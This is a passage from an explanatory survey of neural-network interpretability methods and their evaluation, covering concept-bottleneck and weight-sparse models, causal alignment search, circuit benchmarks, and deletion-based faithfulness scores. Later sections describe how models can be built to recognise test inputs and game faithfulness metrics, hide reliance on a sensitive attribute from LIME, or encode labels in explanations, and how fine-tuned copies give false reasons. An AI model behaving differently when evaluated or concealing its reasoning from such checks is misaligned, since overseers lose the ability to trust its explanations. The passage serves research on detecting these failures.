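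Steering is a more direct test. The researchers added a concept's vector to the activations in earlier layers and checked whether the concept appeared in the text. After the main training, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly their vectors were added. Each vector has a defined role in the final sum, but the earlier layers had not been trained to respond to it. Training the model specifically for steering raised the average score for expressing the chosen concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2 and made the text slightly more fluent.

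### What an exact sum leaves out

The sum would describe only the last step even if every name were accurate and the remainder were zero. The 32 layers before that step compute the activations and are as opaque as those of any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable.

For the sum 36 + 59, a concept such as "arithmetic" might contribute a lot to the score for 95. But its vector is the same for every input and its activation is never negative, so if it adds more to the score for 95 than to the score for 94, it does so for every sum, including 36 + 58, where the answer is 94. The choice between the two answers must therefore come from other concepts or from the remainder. Most of the named concepts are topics, so the deciding contributions are probably unnamed. Even a concept called "the answer is 95" would only repeat the answer, like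 the finished score for 7 in a self-explaining network.

The sum could still help an overseer notice, for example, that a medical answer drew heavily on the concept "advertising". It couldn't show why that concept was active, or rule out that computation several layers earlier had already determined the answer.

### The cost to Steerling's capabilities

The table compares Steerling with open models of similar size. The first column covers the models before instruction training, and the second covers the instruction-trained versions on a different set of tests.

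| Model | Average of seven tests | Average of six tests, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling comes within about 10% of the other models' average. This is correct for the first column, but in the second column Steerling is 26% below the average. Neither gap measures the effect of interpretability alone, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

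For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. They conclude that the layer lowers performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. One reason to expect this is that the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in their smallest model but only 4% in Steerling.

The evidence is thinner for large models. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that models with concepts eventually overtake those without, but the researchers attribute the steeper curves to the smallest models, which the concept layer handicaps most. Steerling used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest of these experiments, and its loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the predicted 2.61. The comparison includes no otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer. The layer may well reduce performance only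 modestly at that size, but nobody has measured this directly.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code without choosing any concepts in advance. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

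The design guarantees only the zero weights, and everything else must be measured. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other component frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Freezing only the circuit's components severely damaged performance, which shows that the model depended on them.

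One circuit, with 12 components and 9 connections, determines whether quoted text closes with a single or double quotation mark. An early neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another outputs a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. If this explanation is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes the list with only one bracket, and stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with two. Both errors occurred in the complete model, and the first also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability.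 Correctly predicting unfamiliar failures is a harder test of an explanation than fitting the examples used to find it.

The researchers picked three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each circuit. Each explanation also covers only one task. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the components had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others didn't. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) starts from single weights instead of tasks and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

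Weight sparsity makes a network easier to inspect, but people still have to propose and test each explanation. Gao and colleagues admit that freezing components at their average values is an imperfect test.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Better software might reduce the computing power needed, but they expect that sparse networks will never be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones.

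One proposal is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to use the wrong mark. A sparse model trained this way might cover one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, with less work than explaining everything the ordinary model does.

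### The distance from frontier models

The table compares Steerling with small models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and frontier models are now far ahead of all of them. In late 2026, frontier models can carry out long programming projects, while Steerling, before its instruction training, solved 8.5% of the short programming exercises in the HumanEval test. Its instruction-trained version scored 29.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions on which guessing would score 25%.

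The two teams draw opposite conclusions about closing this gap. Madsen and colleagues consider an interpretable frontier model feasible, since their concept layer would make up less than 1% of its parameters. Gao and colleagues say that training one from scratch with their method will be infeasible, and they hope instead to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Weight sparsity requires more compute largely because it restricts every layer, whereas Steerling adds an explanation of the last step to an otherwise ordinary transformer.

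## Testing a proposed mechanism in a finished network

Most models, including the most capable ones, use none of these designs, so anyone who wants to explain them has to work with their weights as they are. One method reuses the swaps from interchange intervention training. An investigator proposes a causal model, searches for activations that might correspond to its variables, and measures the interchange intervention accuracy on a network that was not trained to raise it.

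### Searching for an alignment map

The hard part is finding the right activations. A layer may have thousands of neurons, and a variable needn't correspond to any particular group of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another AND network, which calculates

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

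*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

output = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8

and answers "true" if the output is above zero. It is right on all four inputs.

The causal model again keeps the two inputs separate until the last step. Suppose the investigator pairs the first input with *h*₁ and swaps in its value from (true, true) while the network runs on (false, true). The causal model's answer becomes "true". In the network, *h*₁ becomes 0.60 and *h*₂ stays at 0.94, so the output is −0.26 and the answer is "false". With each input paired to one neuron, 2 of the 32 possible swaps fail.

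But the network's first step only rotates the pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) by 20 degrees. If the investigator rotates (*h*₁, *h*₂) back before swapping, the new coordinates are *x*₁ and *x*₂. Swapping one of them and then undoing the rotation always produces activations that some ordinary input would also produce, so all 32 swaps succeed. The causal model was right, but the investigator had been using the wrong coordinates.

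Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, finds such rotations automatically. It uses the same loss as interchange intervention training but freezes the network's weights and adjusts only the rotation. The investigator still chooses the causal model, the layer, and how many coordinates each variable gets.

They tested it on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The causal model checks each pair and then compares the results. In the first layer, the search found a rotation with an interchange accuracy of 100%, while the best alignment with individual neurons reached 73%. By the third layer, even the best rotation for a network of that size scored 50%, which is chance. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same examples that the search used.

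A perfect score can still mislead people about what a variable represents. In a second experiment, BERT had to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A causal model with a variable for "the first word entails the second" scored 100%. But when the researchers divided the matching activations further, the activations split almost perfectly into one part for each word. BERT was apparently storing the two words there, not the relation between them.

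### Removing everything outside a circuit

Other researchers start with the network instead of a causal model. Like Gao and colleagues with their sparse models, they look for a small circuit that still works when they disable everything outside it, and then interpret its components. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines the circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's.

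A low circuit error shows that the circuit is enough to do the task, but not what any component computes. Using the complete network as the circuit gives an error of zero but explains nothing. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat this as a weaker test than an interchange test, in which the causal model must predict how answers change when its variables change. But removing components tests the parts outside the circuit, which an ordinary interchange test leaves unchanged.

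### Several mechanisms in one network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to know whether either kind of test leads to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit and every group of neurons.

Many circuits had zero error, and several interpretations of the neurons as logic gates fit the same circuit. Two candidate algorithms were also tested, and each reached 100% interchange accuracy in more than one place in the network.

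Swapping activations can reveal different mechanisms in different layers of the same network. Suppose the first layer computes "A or B", "A and B", and a copy of A. The second layer uses these to compute "only A" and "only B", and the output is true if either of those is true. An investigator who swaps activations in the first layer will find that the network computes "A or B, but not both", while one who swaps them in the second layer will find that it computes "only A, or only B". Both are right about the layer they examined, but either would be wrong to claim that theirs is the only mechanism.

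*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one alignment map between a network and a causal model. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement between the two under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict or control a model. That seems reasonable for inputs like those in the test. But two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on new inputs, which are usually the ones an overseer needs the explanation for.

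### The non-linear representation dilemma

The XOR experiment used very simple maps, which only assigned neurons to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* considers the opposite extreme, in which the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Its theorem says that any algorithm for a task then fits any network, with an interchange accuracy of 100%, under five assumptions:

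- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all texts and all digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable a place in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

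The paper argues that these are reasonable for language models. It proves, for example, that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly satisfies the second.

The proof constructs the map explicitly. Since each input produces different activations, the map can convert them into new coordinates, each of which identifies the input by itself. The coordinate assigned to a variable therefore contains enough information to determine that variable's value and everything else about the input.

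A swap combines coordinates from two inputs. The result is usually a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can translate it back into any activations that aren't already in use. The proof assigns each such combination unused activations that make the network give the same answer as the causal model. These never run out, because there are uncountably many suitable activations and only countably many combinations.

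In the AND network, for example, a swap might combine "first coordinate from (true, true)" with "second coordinate from (false, true)". The causal model outputs "true" for this pair, so the map translates the pair into unused activations for which the network also outputs "true". The map is a lookup table of the causal model's outputs. It uses the network only to turn activations into outputs, and it would work equally well for a completely different algorithm.

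Nobody could write out such a table for a real model, so the researchers also tried to learn flexible maps from examples. The map was a small reversible neural network. The language model's task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The causal model had one intermediate variable, which represented the order in which the names appear.

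With this map, the causal model reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on Pythia language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task, so the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers, doesn't cover them. The map must have learned to do the task itself, using the random network's activations as input.

The maps generalised to new sentences containing familiar names, but accuracy was low when the sentences used names absent from the maps' training data. Testing on unseen names is a useful check, because a test set drawn in the usual way would have missed this problem.

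### Limiting the map to rotations

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, which cannot encode a lookup table. In the largest Pythia model tested (410 million parameters), the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only once training was complete. The most flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start of training.

This reply assumes that networks store variables linearly, as directions that a rotation can isolate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in any other way, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* expresses less confidence in the assumption, citing evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in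 a circle. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means, since a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate a plane even if no single direction captures the day.

If the assumption fails, a rotation may miss a real mechanism. In the task with two pairs of objects, the two comparisons seemed hard to find in the third layer with rotations, but a flexible map fitted almost perfectly in all three layers. A low score with rotations could therefore mean that the variable is absent or that the network stores it non-linearly. But a flexible map may compute the variable itself, so a high score with one doesn't establish that the network contains the variable. The paper calls this the non-linear representation dilemma and offers no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be.

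Rotations are not completely safe either. Geiger and colleagues found that rotations could not beat chance on small random networks, but scored higher when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate a more specific problem with a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

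Let *g* be the value of this neuron, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let *n* be the activation that controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Both subjects are singular, so suppose *n* = −0.5 for each. A 45-degree rotation turns *g* and *n* into their sum and their difference, apart from a scaling factor:

| | *g* | *n* | *g* + *n* | *g* − *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
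| "The man" (base) | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "The woman" (source) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After swapping the sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The swap makes *n* positive, and the verb changes from "is" to "are". Only the rotation connects the subject's gender to whether the verb is plural, even though gender appears to control it.

Ordinary runs would refute this theory, since the model still writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". A false theory that gives the right answers on ordinary inputs would be harder to catch. Sutter and colleagues used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations and found such parasite features in pretrained models, in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that high interchange accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

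### A map chosen before training

Interchange intervention training avoids most of these problems because its map is a fixed list of activations with no adjustable numbers. The map therefore can't contain a lookup table or connect two unrelated directions. If a swap has the predicted effect, the network's own weights produced that effect.

An alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the map to raise interchange accuracy. Goodhart's law therefore applies to the search, even though the network was never optimised for that score. The investigator needs a held-out measure, such as interchange accuracy on sentences with new names. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights would also show how much of the score the map can produce by itself.

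A fixed map is likely to fit only a network that developers have trained to match it, so an investigator studying an existing model has to search for a map that fits.

### Circuit-finding methods on known circuits

Gupta and colleagues built their strictly trained transformers to check such methods against known circuits. The full collection, InterpBench, contains 86 networks, and they used the 16 main ones to compare five methods for finding circuits:

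- ACDC intervenes on connections and discards those that have little effect on the output.
- Subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which components it can switch off.
- Edgewise subnetwork probing does the same for connections.
- Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, without intervening on each one separately.
- Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients averages this estimate over several points (ten in this test).

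The researchers scored each method by how well it ranked connections inside the true circuit above those outside it. ACDC did best overall, but its lead over attribution patching with integrated gradients wasn't statistically significant. Edgewise subnetwork probing was a close third, and ordinary attribution patching did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat the original version of subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), although the two had performed about equally in an earlier comparison based largely on circuits found by hand.

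This ranking may not hold for other networks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until both interchange scores reached 100%. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did poorly. Each network also performs only one simple task, whereas a language model performs many with the same components. The test covers only whether a method finds the right connections, not whether anyone can work out what those connections do.

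### Pando: predicting decisions from a hidden rule

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether looking inside a model helps people predict what it will do. The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input gave ten facts, and each copy followed its own decision tree, which used one to four of those facts. A third of the copies learned to state their true reasons, a third to cite facts that their tree ignored, and a third to give no reasons.

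The investigator was also a language model, GPT-5.1. It received ten decisions from a copy, in most cases with the output of one tool, and wrote down a proposed rule. A second model used that rule to predict the copy's decisions on 90 other inputs. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
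| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Gradients measure how strongly the decision responds to small changes in how the network encodes each fact, and relevance patching refines this idea. The logit lens translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they favour. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many separate features, which another model labels. Circuit tracing follows influence from feature to feature, as Anthropic did in its study of how a model adds 36 and 59.

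Asking the model for its reasons worked best when the reasons were true, raising accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by 1.9 points when they were false. Relevance patching helped in all three cases, which is an argument for using it, since an overseer of a real model doesn't know which case applies.

The gains were still small. A simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among the trees consistent with the ten decisions scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% without looking inside the model. Knowing what kind of rule to expect therefore helped nearly as much as the best tool. When the rule used four facts and the copies gave no reasons, relevance patching reached only 60.8%, against 57.2% for the ten decisions alone. An AI agent tried 78 variants of the investigator over about 25 hours and improved on relevance patching by only 1 or 2 points.

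Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools didn't help. In the car-buying copies, whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching and 19% for gradients, but at most about 2% for the other tools they analysed. The logit lens mainly reflected which fact it was applied to. It showed what the input was about, but the investigator needed to know what the copy did with that input.

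### How the test model was trained

Both benchmarks rely on models that researchers built for the purpose. A model organism is a language model deliberately trained to have some odd or undesirable behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the way researchers make a model organism affects how easy it is to interpret.

Researchers trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. This produced 61 models. They made 96 more by distillation, in which a fresh model of a different type is trained on an existing model's answers.

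The results varied widely with the training method, even though the models behaved in nearly the same way. Investigators using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The rate was only 5.6% for distilled copies of models that had learned their quirk from pairs of better and worse answers.

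Researchers usually add a quirk by fine-tuning a finished model on texts about it. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of these texts may leave traces that make the quirk easier to find. A distilled model, by contrast, learns only from answers written in the original model's normal style. The team also tried a more realistic method, working the quirk into one stage of a model's original training. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles or steering.

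The difficulty ranking of the other training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Chance in training probably isn't the main reason, because changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk tested this way. All the models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of these effects in frontier models is unknown.

### Models with unknown mechanisms

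Zhong and colleagues argue that if tools perform poorly on simple planted rules, they will probably do worse on real models. This is plausible, but it assumes that planted mechanisms are easier to find. The distilled models support that assumption, while the tiny gradients in InterpBench count against it, because they may have made some methods score worse than they would on an ordinary network. Benchmark scores depend partly on how people built the test models, so they may not predict how well a tool works on a frontier model, whose mechanisms nobody built to a known plan.

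The best results in Szablewski and colleagues' tests generally came from comparing a model's activations with those of the same model before it acquired the quirk. If a behaviour emerged gradually during ordinary training, an investigator may also lack a suitable earlier model for comparison.

When a network's true mechanism is unknown, the best evidence for a proposed one is probably a correct prediction about something the investigator hadn't used to find it. For example, Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to correctly predict errors on long nested lists. Interchange accuracy can add to this evidence if the investigator reports how flexible the map was, how well it did on a random network, and which rival causal models scored equally well.

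Failing to find a mechanism is much weaker evidence that it is absent. The distilled models with the 5.6% detection rate all had the quirk and showed it about as often as the models they had learned it from.

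## Scores based on deleting words, and how models can be fitted to them

Many explanations highlight the words that supposedly mattered for a prediction, without proposing a mechanism. Researchers usually test them by deleting words and running the model again. This test needs no access to activations and works however the highlights were chosen.

The two most common scores come from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a short film review: "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model is 70% confident that the review is positive, and the explanation highlights "like", "acting", "is" and "great". Without those words, the text reads "I this movie. The", and the model's confidence drops to 40%. With only those words, its confidence rises to 80%.

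Write *f* for the model's confidence in the label it gave the full text *x*, *e* for the highlighted words and *x* ∖ *e* for the rest. Then

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* ∖ *e*) = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3

sufficiency = *f*(*e*) − *f*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1

High comprehensiveness suggests that the explanation hasn't left out much, and high sufficiency suggests that the highlighted words are enough for the prediction. (ERASER itself subtracts the other way round for sufficiency, so lower is better there.)

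Adding the two scores cancels *f*(*x*) and leaves *f*(*e*) − *f*(*x* ∖ *e*), which is 0.4 here and cannot exceed 1. The combined score therefore depends on the full text only through the label. Otherwise it depends on the model's behaviour on *e* and *x* ∖ *e*, two texts that nobody would write.

### What a drop in confidence can mean

Deleting words from a review can leave text like "I this movie. The", which is unlike anything a classifier trained on ordinary reviews has been given. Its confidence may drop because it relied on the missing words, or only because the text has become strange. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) discusses this problem, which also affects larger models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing a single comma can change a language model's output, and that faithfulness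 tests rarely measure this sensitivity separately.

The model's confidence may also stay high when the explanation is right. Film reviews tend to repeat their verdict. On Movies, the film-review part of ERASER, Hsia and colleagues' classifier was still 77.7% confident on average after the highlighted tenth of each review was deleted. That average covers four ways of choosing the highlights, one of them random. A model that can reach the same verdict from the remaining words is robust, which is usually desirable. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) concludes that deletion scores can compare explanations of the same model but shouldn't be used to compare the interpretability of different models.

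*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) still compares two networks by deleting their most important features and treating the larger drop in performance as a sign of stronger faithfulness. The larger drop could equally mean that the network copes badly with missing features.

The results also depend on how researchers delete a word. They can cut it out, put a mask token in its place or, as in *DMDIntel* (2026), replace it with whitespace. They must also choose how many words to delete and in what order. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) identifies at least three such settings in a typical faithfulness score and shows that researchers could choose them to get a flattering result.

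Researchers still use these scores regularly. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) reports both, using log probabilities instead of probabilities, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same formulas.

### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues tried to raise both scores without improving any explanation. They trained a second network, a case detector, to detect whether a text was a full review, only the highlighted words from a review, or the words left after removing them. For the last two, it also had to predict the label the model had given the full review, so with two labels there were five cases.

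They then wrapped the original classifier in a rule. If the detector identifies the input as an ordinary review, the wrapper returns the classifier's usual output. If the detector identifies it as the highlighted words from a positive review, the wrapper outputs "positive" with a confidence of 1. If the detector identifies it as the leftovers of a positive review, the wrapper gives "positive" a confidence of 0. In the example, comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and sufficiency from 0.1 to 0.3, the highest possible values for a model that is 70% confident in its prediction on the full review.

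The table shows results on Movies for three methods and for random highlights. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the text gradually changes from a blank to its real form.

| Highlights chosen by | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Both scores added | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
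| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The classifier's F1 score on ordinary reviews was 92.4 with or without the wrapper, and the highlights were the same too. But with the wrapper, random highlights scored far better than any real method did without it. In the earlier notation, the faithfulness *G* of the explanations didn't change, so almost all of the gain in *M* was error.

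How well the wrapper works depends on the detector's accuracy. On Movies, the detector was right between 85.0% and 93.7% of the time. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it was right 99.8% of the time for LIME's highlights, and the combined score reached its maximum of 1.00. On some other datasets, the detector occasionally misclassified ordinary texts as mutilated, and the F1 score fell by up to about 1.5 points.

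Testing on new reviews wouldn't reveal the wrapper, because these results already come from reviews that were not used in training. A different kind of deletion, such as replacing words with plausible alternatives, might reveal it, because the detector learned to recognise texts with gaps.

Hsia and colleagues wrote the misleading behaviour by hand, so their experiment shows that a model can be built to game the score, but not that ordinary training would produce such a model. A developer who uses the score only to compare explanations of a finished model isn't training the model to score well. The risk is greater if comprehensiveness becomes part of the training loss, because the loss would then fall whenever the model became less confident about the leftovers, even if it relied no more on the highlighted words than before. The detector's accuracy suggests that leftovers are easy to recognise.

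Someone could also use such a wrapper to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute. Hsia and colleagues cite earlier work by Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers that relied on such an attribute for real inputs but behaved differently on the altered inputs that LIME uses. LIME's explanations then didn't rank the attribute first.

### EVAL-X and its blind spot

Jethani and colleagues used a test called EVAL-X to detect codes in rationales. It measures how well a separate evaluator, trained on randomly masked inputs, can predict the label from the explanation alone, which avoids running the original model on strange inputs. A comma used as a code for "positive" shouldn't help this evaluator.

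Hsia and colleagues found a simple way to pass the test that uses nothing about the model except its predicted label. Their method highlights the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. The classifier was right 92.5% of the time. The evaluator was right 61.5% of the time from one highlighted word, 83.7% from ten, and 92.4% from a hundred. They counted a drop of more than 10 points as detection, so the method passed with ten words or more. Someone with access to the evaluator can pass with a single word by searching for one that makes the evaluator give the desired label.

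Unlike the comma, a word such as "superb" is evidence that a review is positive, so the evaluator should use it. The failure here is that the method would highlight the same words for any model that gave the same answer. EVAL-X tests whether the highlighted words support the label, and they can do so without showing how the model reached it.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, partly defend EVAL-X. They call an explanation encoding if the choice of words reveals something about the label beyond what the words themselves reveal. They prove that only non-encoding explanations can get the best possible score when the score is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigns to the right label.

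However, an explanation with a code can still beat many honest ones. One of their examples uses three coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*. If *c* is heads, the label matches *a* 90% of the time, and if *c* is tails, it matches *b* 90% of the time. An explanation that shows only the deciding flip, *a* or *b*, hides the role of *c*. The evaluator, given only *a*, expects a match with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. But because the explanation shows *a* only when *a* matters, it actually matches 90% of the time. The average score is therefore 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3, or −0.44. The same calculation gives the other rows:

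| Explanation | Evaluator's accuracy | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| *c* and the deciding flip | 90% | −0.33 |
| Only the deciding flip | 90% | −0.44 |
| Always *a* | 70% | −0.61 |

Accuracy can't distinguish the first two explanations, which may be one reason Hsia and colleagues, who used accuracy and a related measure, got such good scores. The log-probability does distinguish them. But if an explanation may contain only one flip, as people who want short explanations might require, the one with the code gets the best score available.

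Training can produce this code even when nobody designs it in. Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, trains its selector to do well with a predictor much like the EVAL-X evaluator. Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X on simulated data with a similar structure and let it select one input. It left out the deciding factor on at least 80% of the examples. They also tested it on images made of four patches, in which a colour determined which of two animal pictures gave the label. Allowed one patch, REAL-X chose the relevant animal and left out the colour every time.

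Their remedy, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is 20 times an estimate of how much the choice of inputs reveals about the label beyond what the inputs' values reveal. On the animal images, the penalty lowered the score of the explanation with the code from −0.41 to −0.87, while the score of an explanation without a code, which always showed the same patch, stayed at −0.61.

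STRIPE-X was also applied to explanations from the language model Llama 3. Each review used one adjective for a day and one for a film, and ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". Llama 3 had to judge the film and list every word it had used to do so. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the ending that determined which adjective applied. STRIPE-X flagged this as encoding.

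The penalty depends on estimates from other trained networks, and multiplying it by 20 also multiplies the errors in those estimates. Puli and colleagues suggest training explanations to do well on STRIPE-X but haven't tried it, so nobody knows how reliable the score would be as a training target.

### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

Hsia and colleagues changed the model but not its explanations. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) instead kept the model fixed and changed the explanations. They suggested that if a deletion score really measures the quality of an explanation, one could search for the explanation with the highest score.

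Their target is the sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over every number of highlighted words from none to all, so an explanation is a ranking of the words. The film-review sentences in their test had 19 words on average, and 19 words can be ranked in about 10¹⁷ ways, so they used beam search, which tries each word as the most important, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each by another word, and repeats until every word is ranked. On their hardware it took 4.37 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME.

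They then checked the results on scores that the search had not used, two of which are in the table. The other methods are SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, and occlusion, which deletes one word at a time.

| Method | Target score | Words removed before the decision flips | Decisions flipped by removing the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.006 | 72.3% | 3.4% |
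| Occlusion | 0.469 | 40.6% | 26.4% |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 36.1% | 23.0% |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 25.0% |

Beam search was best on the first held-out score and close to the best on the second. Occlusion always comes first on the second because it ranks words by exactly what that score measures. More generally, a top score can be misleading, since any method comes first on a test that repeats its own definition.

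These held-out scores also rely on deleting words, so they may share the target's weaknesses. Zhou and Shah therefore also ran tests with known answers. They gave each text a random label, inserted a word or sentence that revealed it, and retrained the model, which then had to use the insertion to do well. Beam search and LIME both found all the inserted words. When whole sentences were inserted in texts of one class only, 92% of the words that beam search ranked highest were the right ones, compared with 84% for LIME. When sentences were inserted in both classes, the figures were 67% for beam search and 72% for LIME.

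Optimising the explanation therefore seems to have done little harm here, though the clear lead it gave on the target score mostly disappeared on other kinds of test. The harm was probably limited partly because the model was fixed. The search could exploit the model's existing odd reactions to broken sentences but couldn't create new ones. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of such exploitation by adding random noise to the rankings. Beam search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods but remained the best. However, they deliberately set aside the problem of unnatural texts, so some of the gain may still come from it.

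Free-text explanations are much easier to game than rankings of words. One popular test of these explanations inserts a word into the input and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that a model can get a perfect score by repeating the entire input as its explanation.

### Training a model on masked texts

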